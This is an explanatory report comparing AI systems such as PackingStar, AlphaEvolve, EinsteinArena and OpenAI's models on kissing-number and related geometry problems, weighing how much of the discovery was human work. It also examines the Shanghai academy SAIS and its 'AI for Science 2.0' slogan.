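The system most similar to PackingStar is AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind published in 2022. It also used reinforcement learning to play a game with tables of numbers, but its aim was to multiply matrices faster. The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaTensor started from a three-dimensional table that encodes the calculation. Each move subtracted a simpler table representing one multiplication, and AlphaTensor scored higher if it took fewer moves to turn every entry into zero. It found a method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0.

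FunSearch, from 2023, searched for programs that produce mathematical objects. A language model wrote many variants of a short Python function, and FunSearch ran each one, scored the object it produced and gave the model the best variants as examples for the next round. One of these programs produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, searching among programs can favour simple and structured objects, because many of the best mathematical objects can be described in short code.

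*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) contrasts AlphaTensor, which outputs the mathematical object itself, with AlphaEvolve, which usually outputs a program that produces the object. PackingStar resembles AlphaTensor in this respect because it outputs a Gram matrix.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is FunSearch's successor. FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite a file of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples from larger models, according to the paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025).

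The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns a score. The user can also add advice, equations or research papers. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some high-scoring programs from a database.
2. It shows them to a language model, with their scores, and asks for changes to the code.
3. It runs the changed program and scores the result.
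4. It stores promising programs in the database, which keeps a variety of approaches so that the search does not settle on one too early.

For most mathematical problems, the programs in the database are search methods. Each gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, but the program it writes can then test millions of candidates with little computation. Programs that make large changes tend to do well early and those that fine-tune tend to do well later, so the final construction often comes from several different programs run in sequence.

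Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. They also tested it on matrix multiplication, the problem AlphaTensor was built for, using 54 sizes of matrix. It beat the best known method for 14 sizes, matched it for 38 and fell short for two. Two of the best known methods came from AlphaTensor, and AlphaEvolve matched both. It also found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Within three years a general-purpose system had largely caught up with a specialised one, although AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices in restricted arithmetic was still unbeaten.

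The amount of work people have to do varies a lot. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours. But for one problem about differences between whole numbers, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record until the researchers showed it code for a known construction. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The kissing problem is one of the easier cases because the overlap between spheres is an obvious thing to score.

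### Dimension 11: 592 by symmetry, 593 by AlphaEvolve

In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve beat a record that Mikhail Ganzhinov had set without AI. In 2022 he raised the lower bounds from 500 to 510 in dimension 10, from 582 to 592 in dimension 11 and from 1,606 to 1,932 in dimension 14. He told HIIT that he had made the problem smaller by looking only for highly symmetric arrangements.

The method starts with a group of rotations and reflections and a chosen vector. The vector's orbit is the set of all positions to which the group can carry it. A hexagon, for example, has 12 symmetries. If the vector points to a corner, its orbit is the six corners, because two of the 12 symmetries, one reflection and the identity (doing nothing), leave any given corner in place. A vector that points anywhere else, except to the middle of a side, has an orbit of 12, which is too crowded for a kissing configuration.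 The aim is to find groups and starting vectors that give large orbits without crowding.

Symmetry also reduces the checking. Every vector in an orbit has the same set of cosines with the others, so only one of them needs to be compared with the rest. The 240 vectors of the best configuration in 8 dimensions form a single orbit, so checking it takes 239 comparisons instead of 28,680. However, this kind of search misses arrangements with little or no symmetry.

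AlphaEvolve's users asked only for a fixed number of spheres that do not overlap, with no requirement of symmetry. Each pair of spheres whose centres were a distance d less than 2 apart added 2 − d to a penalty, and the evolved programs searched for an arrangement that brought the total to zero. With 593 spheres, there are 175,528 pairs.

A nearly zero penalty is not a proof, so Novikov and colleagues give an exact version with whole-number coordinates. The 593 points lie at slightly different distances from the centre, but the longest of these distances is smaller than the distance between any two of the points. In any triangle formed by the centre and two of the points, the longest side is therefore between the two points, and the largest angle is at the centre. The largest angle of a triangle is always at least 60 degrees. Moving every point to a distance of 2 from the centre does not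 change these angles, so the result is a valid kissing configuration. A computer can check the distances with whole numbers, without rounding.

In this arrangement, the angle at the centre between any two of the 593 outer spheres is more than 60 degrees, so no two of them touch, and PackingStar's preliminary search cannot find it.

### EinsteinArena and the jump to 604

Ganzhinov said in October 2025 that the bound in dimension 11 was still weak and could go well beyond 600. Six months later it reached 604, on a public platform where AI agents with different owners work on the same open problems. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes how this happened. (Together AI, which sells computing for AI, built the platform and opened it in March 2026.)

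Agents on EinsteinArena can read a problem and the program that checks solutions, submit their own solutions, and see how others scored. They can also post partial results and comments in a discussion thread. An agent can therefore continue from another's best attempt instead of starting again.

On 8 April an agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted a construction far better than any before it, but some of its spheres overlapped very slightly. Other agents spent the next few days removing the overlaps. The organisers had to rewrite the checking program overnight because ordinary computer decimals were no longer precise enough to rank the attempts. When spheres move by tiny amounts, the distances between them change almost in proportion, so finding the right corrections is close to solving a large set of linear equations. The agents used LSQR, a standard method for such equations, and reduced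 the total overlap from about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁰. They then replaced numbers such as 1.9999… with the whole numbers they seemed to be approaching. By 11 April they had an exact arrangement of 604 spheres.

Sharing clearly helped turn an approximate arrangement into an exact one. It is less clear whether sharing led to the approximate arrangement, because one agent made the large jump and Together AI does not explain how. On another problem, about overlapping functions, more than ten agents submitted 22 constructions, and none beat the one from Together AI's own agents.

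Cohn and Li now list a lower bound of 604 and an upper bound of 868 in dimension 11. AlphaEvolve and EinsteinArena have together added 12 spheres to Ganzhinov's 592, which closes about 4 per cent of the gap between his construction and the upper bound.

### Can a search with coordinates work in high dimensions?

In a short supplement on AlphaEvolve in version 3 of the PackingStar preprint, Ma and colleagues repeat their objections that coordinate searches are unstable and scale badly. They suggest that AlphaEvolve probably found its 593 spheres by adjusting Ganzhinov's arrangement of 592. They expected this kind of adjustment to be hard to repeat in other dimensions because some spheres in Ganzhinov's arrangement are loose.

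The suggestion about 593 is probably wrong. Novikov and colleagues say they started their mathematical searches from simple or random constructions, although the language models may have drawn on published work.

Instability is a real difficulty, as the checking program on EinsteinArena showed, but the agents overcame it within days by using more digits and then whole numbers. Searching with coordinates also worked in dimension 12, as it had in dimension 11, and produced Takhanov and colleagues' arrangement of 841 spheres. Beating the old record of 840 was not easy. *GigaEvo* (2025), which describes an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, had aimed to do so, but the record stood until June 2026.

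The argument about scale is stronger. A 25-dimensional configuration with 197,056 spheres has about 19 billion pairs, over 100,000 times as many as AlphaEvolve's arrangement in dimension 11. If every sphere can move freely, calculating the penalty even once takes a lot of work, and the search may need to do it millions of times. None of the records in dimensions 25 to 31 came from this kind of search.

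But PackingStar only had to choose a few hundred Leech vectors at a time for a known construction, a task at which Kallal, Kan and Wang had done nearly as well without any learning. Version 3 therefore compares a search that started from the Leech lattice to one that started from almost nothing. It reports no test of both systems in the same dimension with the same computing time.

Coordinates can also work in high dimensions if most of the arrangement stays fixed. Takhanov and Yun used them to add spheres to PackingStar's configurations. In 26 dimensions, describing every sphere separately takes nearly five million numbers, but describing the rotation of one rigid block and the direction of a new sphere takes only 350. The important step in these dimensions is reducing the problem to a manageable number of choices, for example by using a short list of cosines or a rigid block.

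A user could also ask a system like AlphaEvolve to write programs that choose from the Leech vectors. General-purpose agents such as Qiushi Engine and Claude Opus 5.5 have since done similar work.

Takhanov and Yun date the revised PackingStar preprint to June 2026, two months after the agents on EinsteinArena reached 604. The revised version is milder about AlphaEvolve and calls the two approaches complementary.

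### Optimising and creating

Ma and colleagues conclude their comparison in version 3 by saying that AlphaEvolve shows AI can "optimize" geometry, while PackingStar shows AI can "create" it. They argue that AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres have no clear geometric structure, whereas mathematicians can analyse what PackingStar finds.

This description fits some of the results. PackingStar's 81 vectors in 12 dimensions have a simple recipe, and studying them led to records in dimensions 20 and 21. The description fits the seven kissing number records less well, because those came from improving part of a known construction, which people usually call optimising.

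An arrangement found with coordinates can also have structure that nobody saw at first. Takhanov, for example, has since written a paper on a construction underlying the 841-sphere arrangements, which uses quaternions (numbers with four components). *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* reports that The Station, another group of AI agents, has produced theorems about the structure of 604-sphere arrangements in dimension 11.

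AlphaEvolve has also contributed to more general mathematics. It found a general construction for sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. A second Google system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* also describes two constructions that inspired papers by the mathematician Terence Tao, one of its authors. Whether a system is optimising or creating depends more on the problem, and on what people do with the output, than on whether the search uses coordinates.

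### What did OpenAI prove about spheres and distances?

AlphaEvolve, EinsteinArena and PackingStar all found examples, which give lower bounds. In 2026 OpenAI announced two geometry results of a different kind, both from models that write mathematical arguments.

On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of its Astra model, including new upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions. In Murtagh's words, this result broke a 48-year-old barrier. OpenAI says that its bounds go "down to the Cohn–Elkies threshold", a reference to Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, who adapted Delsarte's method from points on a sphere to packings of all of space. The result proves that packings above a certain density are impossible, but it does not provide a denser packing, so it does not improve on what PackingStar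 did.

A second result in the same announcement is closer to the kissing problem. It gives "exponentially improved" upper bounds on the size of binary error-correcting codes, with similar results for spherical codes in high dimensions. However, an exponential improvement may not help in a given dimension. Suppose the ratio of the new bound to the old one is 0.99 raised to the power of the dimension. The new bound is then more than 20,000 times smaller in 1,000 dimensions but only 22 per cent smaller in 25, and bounds of this type often contain another factor that cancels such a small gain. The list that Cohn and Li revised in September 2026 still takes all its upper bounds in dimensions up to 24 from older work.

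OpenAI's other result disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 square grid with neighbouring points one unit apart has 180 such pairs. Shrinking the grid so that five steps make one unit raises the number to 268, because 3² + 4² = 5² and so points three steps apart in one direction and four in the other are also one unit apart. Erdős used larger grids and distances that occur in more ways. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any fixed positive ε, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

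Disproving this means showing that for some fixed ε, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for arbitrarily large n. Like PackingStar's results, the disproof shows that better arrangements exist but doesn't establish the best possible. However, it covers infinitely many values of n, so checking examples by computer could never be enough. The best known upper bound on the number of pairs, from 1984, grows like n^(4/3), and the true growth rate of the maximum is still unknown.

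This result drew stronger reactions than most AI constructions. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, who called it "a milestone in AI mathematics", and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* says that the result came from a straightforward query to a chatbot. OpenAI found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model.

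In this kind of work, people supply the question but no evaluator, because a half-finished proof can't be given a partial score. Checking is also harder, since a short program can confirm that 604 spheres do not overlap, but a proof needs an expert reader or a formal version. For the ten August results, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote formal versions in Lean, a proof-checking language. OpenAI says finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000.

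### Where a specialised system still has an advantage

PackingStar works best when a good arrangement is very large and regular and uses only a few cosines. It can then use exact arithmetic to rule out most candidates in its game, and it can collect many different arrangements of the same size. Ma and colleagues count more than 8,000 arrangements across all dimensions. A search that keeps only the best arrangement would miss the patterns in such a collection. The sets of 496 Leech vectors, for example, came from one of these patterns.

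Some of these results have also outlasted the records. Qiushi Engine used PackingStar's sets of 496 in one of its 27-dimensional constructions. In five of the seven dimensions, the best arrangements reported by early November 2026 were still PackingStar's with a few spheres added, though this may be partly because few people had tried those dimensions.

Adjusting coordinates has worked better than PackingStar's approach for irregular arrangements. It produced the records in dimensions 11 and 12, while PackingStar has set no record for the ordinary kissing problem below dimension 25. PackingStar's advantage on regular arrangements may shrink, because a general-purpose agent can now write a specialised search when a problem needs one.

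| System | What it searched | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Ways to break up a table that encodes matrix multiplication | Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of zeros and ones, with 1 + 1 = 0 | 47 multiplications instead of 49 |
| FunSearch (2023) | Short Python functions | Cap sets in 8 dimensions | 512 points instead of 496 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Programs that search for coordinates | Kissing number in dimension 11 | 593 spheres instead of 592 |
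| PackingStar (2025) | Gram matrices with a short list of cosines | Kissing numbers in dimensions 25 to 31 | Seven records, by 8 to 5,476 spheres |
| EinsteinArena (2026) | Coordinates, improved by several agents in turn | Kissing number in dimension 11 | 604 spheres instead of 593 |
| OpenAI's unreleased model (May 2026) | Mathematical arguments | Unit distances in the plane | Erdős's conjecture disproved |
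| OpenAI's Astra (August 2026) | Mathematical arguments | Density of sphere packings in high dimensions | Better upper bounds |
| Qiushi Engine (2026) | Different representations for different dimensions | Kissing numbers in 19 dimensions between 25 and 55 | 19 new lower bounds |

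## How much of the discovery was human work?

People chose the problems, supplied the construction for dimensions 25 to 31, worked out the structure of many of the new arrangements and proved the upper bounds. PackingStar did most of the searching. The team describes the project similarly, but mathematicians had also divided the work this way in earlier computer searches.

According to Wang, the team has a stable routine in which people set the boundaries of the research, the AI builds and searches at high speed, and people verify the results and draw abstractions from them. Wang contrasts this with AI that only helps with calculations. In their revised text, Ma and colleagues say that PackingStar opens a "new mode of mathematical discovery". They describe a division of labour in which AI exposes the hidden structure of large search spaces and people turn the patterns into concepts and proofs.

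### Setting up the search

The preliminary search is meant to suggest the cosines for each game, but people interpreted its output. The author contributions statement credits Minghao Liu, Chengdong Ma and Théo Tao Zhaowei with discovering the cosine patterns through simulation.

In high dimensions the preliminary search is impractical as described, because it goes through every choice of n − 1 spheres among those already placed. With only 100 spheres in 24 dimensions, there are about 2.5 × 10²² choices. The search was unnecessary for the Leech vectors, because mathematicians already knew the cosines of the angles between them.

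Restricting the search to Leech vectors was probably the most important choice. It reduced the possible directions from infinitely many to 196,560. The lifting construction from 2011 determined which sets of these vectors would be useful and how many spheres each extra vector would add.

People also guided the 31-dimensional construction, which produced the largest gain. The author contributions credit Zihao Mao with "practical insights and metrics" for exploring lattices and error-correcting codes, particularly for this construction. Most of the gain came from dividing 126 directions into 42 equilateral triangles, chosen from 672 possible triangles so that each direction belongs to exactly one. This is a different kind of problem from adding vectors to a matrix, and general-purpose software for such covering puzzles has existed for decades. Ma and colleagues say PackingStar found the division,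 but it is hard to tell how much guidance it had.

The same uncertainty applies to the restart that led from sets of 488 Leech vectors to sets of 496. The program can cut out the blocks automatically, but according to the revised text, the settings of the next game depend on the "intended continuation experiment". This suggests that a person decided the purpose of each game.

### "Without any human-designed priors"

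In the conclusion of version 3 of their preprint, Ma and colleagues write that PackingStar was trained from scratch "without any human-designed priors", where a prior is knowledge that people build into a system before it starts to learn. Taken literally, this is wrong for dimensions 25 to 31, because they also describe the restriction to Leech vectors and write in a figure caption that the starting matrix "can leverage geometric priors".

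The most charitable reading is that it refers only to the training. A chess program can learn without studying human games, even though people give it the rules. Similarly, the Corrector learned from rewards without being shown examples of good removals, though the Leech restriction was one of the rules it was given.

This reading is reasonable for the training, but the kissing problem doesn't require the restriction. A configuration in 25 dimensions doesn't have to contain any Leech vectors. People chose to start from them because this had worked before, which is like giving a chess program a book of openings.

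The revised version also describes human-designed aids to the training. The Corrector's network learns to represent two vectors similarly if the program puts them in the same group based on counts of their cosines. The Filler sorts partial matrices with algebraic labels that John Conway and Neil Sloane used to classify similar objects. The revised text describes dimensions 25 to 31 more accurately, as a test of what PackingStar can do with "a classical construction framework".

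### What the program learned

The Filler, which has no neural network, keeps a tree of the moves it has tried and favours those that led to large matrices. Once it leaves the tree, it adds permitted vectors at random until no more fit. It does this several times and keeps the largest result.

The Corrector is a neural network with 35.5 million parameters. It calculates a probability for each vector outside the core, and the program then keeps the vector with that probability.

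Kallal, Kan and Wang's search had removed Leech vectors at random, whereas PackingStar learned which ones to remove. PackingStar may have reached sets of 496 instead of 488 because of this training, the restart from a well-chosen block, or greater computing power. Running PackingStar with random removals would help separate these explanations.

### Recognising the structures

A game produces a large table of cosines, and people had to work out what it represented. For example, with the 13-dimensional arrangement of 1,146 spheres, Ma and colleagues first sorted the vectors into four groups by how often each cosine occurred in their rows. Two of the groups, with 54 and 84 vectors, occupied only six and seven dimensions. Removing them left 1,008 vectors.

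The researchers then calculated the eigenvalues of the remaining Gram matrix. The nonzero eigenvalues give the total squared length of all the vectors along each of 13 perpendicular directions, and they were 84 in six directions and 72 in the other seven. Since 6 × 84 and 7 × 72 both equal 504, half of the total squared length lay in a six-dimensional space and half in a seven-dimensional one.

Projecting the vectors onto the two spaces gave the best known kissing configurations in six and seven dimensions. Each vector was repeated 14 times in six dimensions and eight times in seven. This led the team to the recipe of paired blocks.

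In version 3 of the paper, the team thanks Henry Cohn for "helping us identify the new structures we discovered" and for suggestions that greatly helped its work on stricter angle limits. In the revised version, the team still thanks him for discussions, comments and suggestions, but no longer mentions help in identifying structures.

However, the revised supplement calls the recipe for 252 vectors in 14 dimensions "Cohn's construction", which suggests that Cohn supplied it. PackingStar also found arrangements of 252 vectors that do not follow this recipe.

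### Proving more than a search can

In version 3, Ma and colleagues list as a limitation that PackingStar cannot prove optimality. The proofs in the revised version use methods that mathematicians had developed for other codes. For the three-point bound, the team followed Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst, who used it in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds* (2024) to prove, for example, that a known code of 77 points in 21 dimensions is optimal. Computers do much of the calculation in such proofs, but without reinforcement learning.

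The author contributions credit Théo Tao Zhaowei and Chengdong Ma with the mathematical analysis in the revised supplement. Some of this analysis goes well beyond describing PackingStar's output. For example, they consider sets of vectors in n dimensions where no two vectors have a cosine above 1/4 and each vector is at 120 degrees to at least 2(n − 1) others, and prove that in dimensions 2 to 46, such sets exist only in dimensions 2, 6 and 22.

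The proof first shows that a certain matrix of whole numbers has (10 − n)/4 as an eigenvalue. A rational eigenvalue of such a matrix must be a whole number, so the dimension n can only be 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 46. Inequalities for the cosines then rule out nine of these twelve dimensions. PackingStar's configurations helped prompt the question, but a search for examples could not have ruled out those dimensions.

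### Who found the 352 vectors?

The two versions differ in how they credit the record of 352 vectors in 22 dimensions. Version 3 marks it as an improvement by people. In the revised version, Ma and colleagues list it among the bounds "discovered by PackingStar" and mark only the code connected with the Fischer group as the result of human analysis. A second table in the supplement also marks the 352 vectors as a discovery by PackingStar.

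The revised text gives no reason for the change. PackingStar may have found the arrangement in a later run, or the team may have changed its mind about what counts as a discovery by the system.

Version 3's account of the original discovery seems more likely. Someone who knew the 176 lines behind the arrangement only had to take both directions along each one and compare the total with the old record. PackingStar's other results could have prompted that comparison without the program building the arrangement.

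### The code of 867 points

In the abstract of the revised version, Ma and colleagues write that PackingStar's findings "directly inspire subsequent breakthroughs by mathematicians". Their example in the introduction is a code of 867 vectors in 18 dimensions with a largest cosine of 5/14. They say the code uses construction rules and blocks that PackingStar uncovered.

They do not name the people who built it or cite a publication about it. They cite only Cohn's table, for the record that the new code beat. The archived table is older than PackingStar, so it can't be the source of the new code.

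The team's other results give some idea of how good the code is. The team lists 869 vectors as the previous record in 18 dimensions for a largest cosine of 3/8, which allows angles down to about 68.0 degrees. The new code has almost as many vectors under a stricter limit of 5/14, which requires angles of at least 69.1 degrees. But the team's own search through pieces of known configurations then raised the record for 3/8 to 1,155, so there was a lot of room for improvement in this range.

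It is hard to judge how much PackingStar contributed to the code without knowing who built it or how. Takhanov and Yun's September 2026 work is a better documented example of mathematicians building on the system's results, because they published their method and named the configurations they started from.

### Outside opinions

Wang's article quotes no outside mathematician. The only person it cites by name on the project is Wu Libo, who chairs the council of SAIS, one of the institutions behind PackingStar.

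Henry Cohn, who would be an obvious person to ask, is not independent of the project. He advised the team, helped develop the lifting construction and the proof method it used, and keeps the tables against which it measured its records.

### Is this way of working new?

Computer searches for spherical codes followed the same pattern long before PackingStar. In *Finding and Investigating Exact Spherical Codes*, Jeffrey Wang (2009) used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of points, treating the points as if they repelled each other. He then proved that exact versions of the codes exist, studied the most interesting ones and catalogued everything he found.

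Two of those codes have a simple structure that resembles PackingStar's arrangement of 578 vectors. In six dimensions, 20 points form two parallel layers of ten, each made of opposite pairs along five perpendicular axes. In seven dimensions, 24 points form two similar layers of 12. In both projects, a person set the problem, a computer produced coordinates or cosines, and people checked and explained the results.

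Single discoveries have led to general constructions before. *Few-cosine spherical codes and Barnes–Wall lattices* (2008) started from a code of 64 vectors in 14 dimensions that Brandon Ballinger, Henry Cohn and two colleagues had discovered while studying codes that minimise many kinds of energy at once. That code inspired a general procedure for building codes with only three cosines, and led to another code with 256 vectors in 16 dimensions. The team made the same kind of abstraction when it turned one 13-dimensional arrangement into a recipe that works in several dimensions.

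People were also still setting records without machine learning. In 2024 Cohn and Li improved five bounds by 3 to 12 per cent, mainly by changing the signs in an old construction. They did most of that work while Li was a summer intern at Microsoft Research.

The newer parts of PackingStar are its learned removals, its repeated reuse of blocks from finished matrices and the number of arrangements it produced. Having so many arrangements let the team look for features shared by those of the same size, such as the neighbour counts common to all the sets of 81 vectors.

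People designed PackingStar's search and did most of the mathematics needed to understand what it found. The project was a larger and partly automated version of an established way of working. Later in 2026, AI agents took over more of this work, writing their own search programs, proving results about the constructions and drafting the papers.

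## What does the Shanghai academy mean by "AI for Science 2.0"?

"AI for Science 2.0" (科学智能2.0) is a slogan for research in which many scientists share AI platforms. The name implies an earlier era, when a few scientists who were also skilled AI engineers produced the results. SAIS has helped build one such shared platform, NovaInspire, and Wang reports that it now includes PackingStar's main methods. PackingStar looks more like a product of the earlier era, because a small team of specialists built it for one family of problems.

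### A city, a university and an academy

The city government and Fudan University set up SAIS in 2023 as a "new R&D institute", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai* (2026). In Chinese policy, this label covers research organisations with several backers and more freedom over hiring and management than university departments have. The city's account does not give the academy's budget or each founder's share of it.

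Jiang writes in the People's Daily that Fudan opened a cloud computing platform for research in June 2023, and that Yuan Qi, a professor there, and his colleagues then proposed to the city's leaders that China should develop large AI models for science. They had approval within a week, and the academy officially opened that September.

Qi became its president. According to his Fudan profile, he earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, taught at Purdue University and later became chief AI scientist at Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. He also led the building of Alibaba's first large system for running machine learning across many computers, so he had worked on shared platforms long before SAIS existed. The chair of SAIS, Wu Libo, is an assistant to Fudan's president.

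The academy works with 43 research teams at Fudan. Its own staff are 33 years old on average, and 40 per cent of them have substantial engineering experience from large technology companies. Fudan University's *Partners* page describes the academy's mission as driving basic research with new AI methods and turning the results into industrial applications. The academy has also helped to start companies.

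PackingStar is only partly a SAIS project. Version 3 of the paper by Ma and colleagues has nine authors, of whom five give SAIS as an affiliation, seven give Peking University and two give Fudan. The three joint first authors belong to both SAIS and Peking University. The two from Fudan are Qi and Yuan Cheng, a vice-dean of SAIS.

### Where does the "2.0" come from?

The idea behind the slogan is easy to find in what SAIS's leaders say, but the number is hard to trace to a definition of their own. Fudan and SAIS published a long survey of the field in 2025, with support from the publisher Springer Nature. In it, 徐, 程 and colleagues (2025), in *科学智能白皮书 2025* (roughly, "AI for Science White Paper 2025"), define AI for Science as the sum of two things: new AI developed for scientific research, and research driven by AI. They say that each advances the other and that together they change how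 people do science. The definition does not divide the field into versions. (程 is Yuan Cheng.)

Cheng came closer to the idea of a second era when Fudan launched NovaInspire at a Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. Zhou (2025), in *Shanghai university launches AI platform for global scientific collaboration*, quotes him on how it should work. A scientist proposes a question, and a large AI model works out which subtasks it involves and what expertise each needs. The platform posts the subtasks and recommends them to suitable researchers, who can then team up. A scientist with a good question would no longer need every skill or need to know the right people. According to Jiang, SAIS and its partners presented the concepts of "scientist-centered design" and "accelerating scientific discovery" at the launch.

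This was a change of emphasis for Qi. In 2022 he called AI the telescope and microscope of a new era, and said nobody yet knew whether an AI scientist would one day discover laws by itself, as Xinmin Weekly (2022) reported. In that comparison, AI is an instrument for someone who knows how to use it, whereas Cheng was describing a way of organising many people's work.

Other Chinese research leaders divide the field's history in similar ways. In August 2026 the mathematician E Weinan said that AI for Science had entered its "second half", moving from building tools to restructuring the whole research system, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform of Research* (2026). A month later Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory (which is separate from SAIS), described three stages in a speech, 周 (2026), *“AGI4S六问”之再思考，人工智能与科学发现，双轮驱动新范式变革*.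 They are AI "for" science, in which specialists have to bring AI to the scientists; AI "in" science, in which AI takes part in the whole research process; and AI "and" science, in which the two fields shape each other. The barrier to using AI falls at each stage, which is close to what "2.0" means. But E and Zhou draw their lines in different places, so these labels probably reflect where each speaker wants the field to go more than a datable change.

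PackingStar is connected to the slogan through NovaInspire. Wang never uses the phrase "AI for Science 2.0", but reports Wu's explanation that SAIS uses an open platform to break scientific goals into parts, and engineering to offset the uncertainty of exploration. The article presents PackingStar as a result of this approach. This claim is about how SAIS supports research, and it could be true even if PackingStar is a specialised system.

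### What did the engineering save?

Wang reports that the PackingStar team wrote its own low-level operators, reorganised its calculations on graphics processors (GPUs) and set up automatic checkpoints for jobs running on about a thousand GPUs. These changes made the search several times faster and saved more than 100,000 GPU-hours.

An operator is a small program that carries out one step of a calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. Standard operators usually write each result to memory, and the next operator has to read it back. A custom operator can combine several steps and avoid much of this reading and writing. PackingStar's tests of possible vectors are well suited to custom operators because each test needs little arithmetic.

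A checkpoint is a saved copy of a job's current state. Large jobs need them because some piece of hardware is always about to fail. If a GPU runs for five years on average before it breaks, a group of a thousand will have a failure about every 44 hours. Suppose that one failure stops the whole job after 40 hours. Starting again from the beginning wastes 40,000 GPU-hours, whereas with hourly checkpoints the loss is at most 1,000. Three such failures would be enough to explain the whole saving that Wang reports. (If the GPUs are working on separate games, a failure costs far less.)

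A thousand GPUs would use 100,000 GPU-hours in just over four days, so the saving is smaller than it sounds. If the new code was three times as fast, and this explains the entire saving, the project used about 50,000 GPU-hours instead of 150,000. Wang gives neither the total nor the baseline, and a slow first version of the code would make any later saving look bigger.

Still, the engineering probably helped the research. The sets of 496 Leech vectors came from a restarted search, and a team can try more restarts if each one takes hours instead of days. Wang similarly says the saving allowed faster and more controllable research as well as lower costs.

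### NovaInspire and Dasheng

SAIS developed NovaInspire with Fudan and INF, a Shanghai technology company. By March 2026 the platform offered more than 400 scientific models and tools, 22 petabytes of data and records of 500 million papers and patents, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. The number of scientists who use the platform and what they have achieved with it would be better evidence for a second era than the amount of material it offers.

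On 1 March 2026, about two weeks after the PackingStar announcement, SAIS added an AI agent called Dasheng. A user describes a research project in ordinary language, and Dasheng breaks it into tasks, chooses tools and carries out the tasks. SAIS intends it for fields including the life sciences, earth sciences and humanities. Dasheng means "Great Sage", a title of the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*, who can turn his hairs into copies of himself. The agent can likewise run several copies of itself in parallel when a job is long or complicated.

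Dasheng also differs from Cheng's original plan. In July 2025 he wanted the platform to pass subtasks to other scientists, but Dasheng does them itself. This still helps someone who lacks AI skills, but it brings fewer people together.

Most of the academy's best-known models serve a single field. Suiren is for materials, Nvwa for drug design and Fuxi for weather forecasting, while PI@Climate is a language model for climate science. In July 2026 SAIS opened 神珍, a more general science model that handles several types of data. 机器之心's *打破模态壁垒，11B通用底座，上智院开放多模态科学基础模型「神珍」* (2026) contrasts this 11-billion-parameter "general base" with the specialised models of the past few years, which had done well on single tasks such as predicting protein structure.

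### Which era does PackingStar belong to?

PackingStar has one feature of the second era, organised engineering support. A few mathematicians with a good idea would have struggled to keep a thousand GPUs in use, and SAIS offers its research teams computing power and colleagues from industry. Zhou Bowen's comparison with Thomas Edison's Menlo Park laboratory fits this side of the project well. He argues that the laboratory, where specialists from several fields worked closely together and ran experiments in parallel, was Edison's great contribution and that the light bulb was a by-product.

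But Menlo Park was a workshop for Edison's own staff, and PackingStar was likewise used by the people who built it. They needed to know both reinforcement learning and the geometry of the Leech lattice. This closely resembles the first era in the slogan.

A fair test of "2.0" would be whether a coding theorist with no knowledge of reinforcement learning could set up a new search on NovaInspire without help from PackingStar's makers. Wang says only that the platform has stored the "key operators and methods", which may mean a tool anyone can use or fast matrix code that other engineers at SAIS can adapt.

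Something like a second era did begin for the kissing problem in the autumn of 2026, but it came from elsewhere. Lin and Kamenetsky each set records by directing a general-purpose AI agent, without a specialised system. Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine is another example. Zhao reports that it had already worked in more than ten disciplines, and that in optics it reviewed the literature, designed a study and analysed the data in a little over ten hours. Its makers could then use the same system on kissing numbers. If the aim is to let many scientists use AI without first becoming AI engineers, these agents demonstrate it more convincingly than PackingStar does.

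### Have its methods reached another field?

According to Wang, NovaInspire uses what it has stored from PackingStar to support "high-dimensional optimisation" in areas such as new materials and drug discovery. The article names no material, drug or research group that has benefited, though it appeared within days of the announcement and could hardly have reported results from other fields by then. The accounts published after the Dasheng launch give no example either. Jiang and the city government both describe SAIS's work on materials and drugs in some detail, but neither mentions PackingStar.

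Some parts should transfer easily. Checkpoints work for almost any long calculation, and faster matrix operators are useful wherever the same kind of matrix comes up. But these are ordinary engineering gains, and other groups have their own versions.

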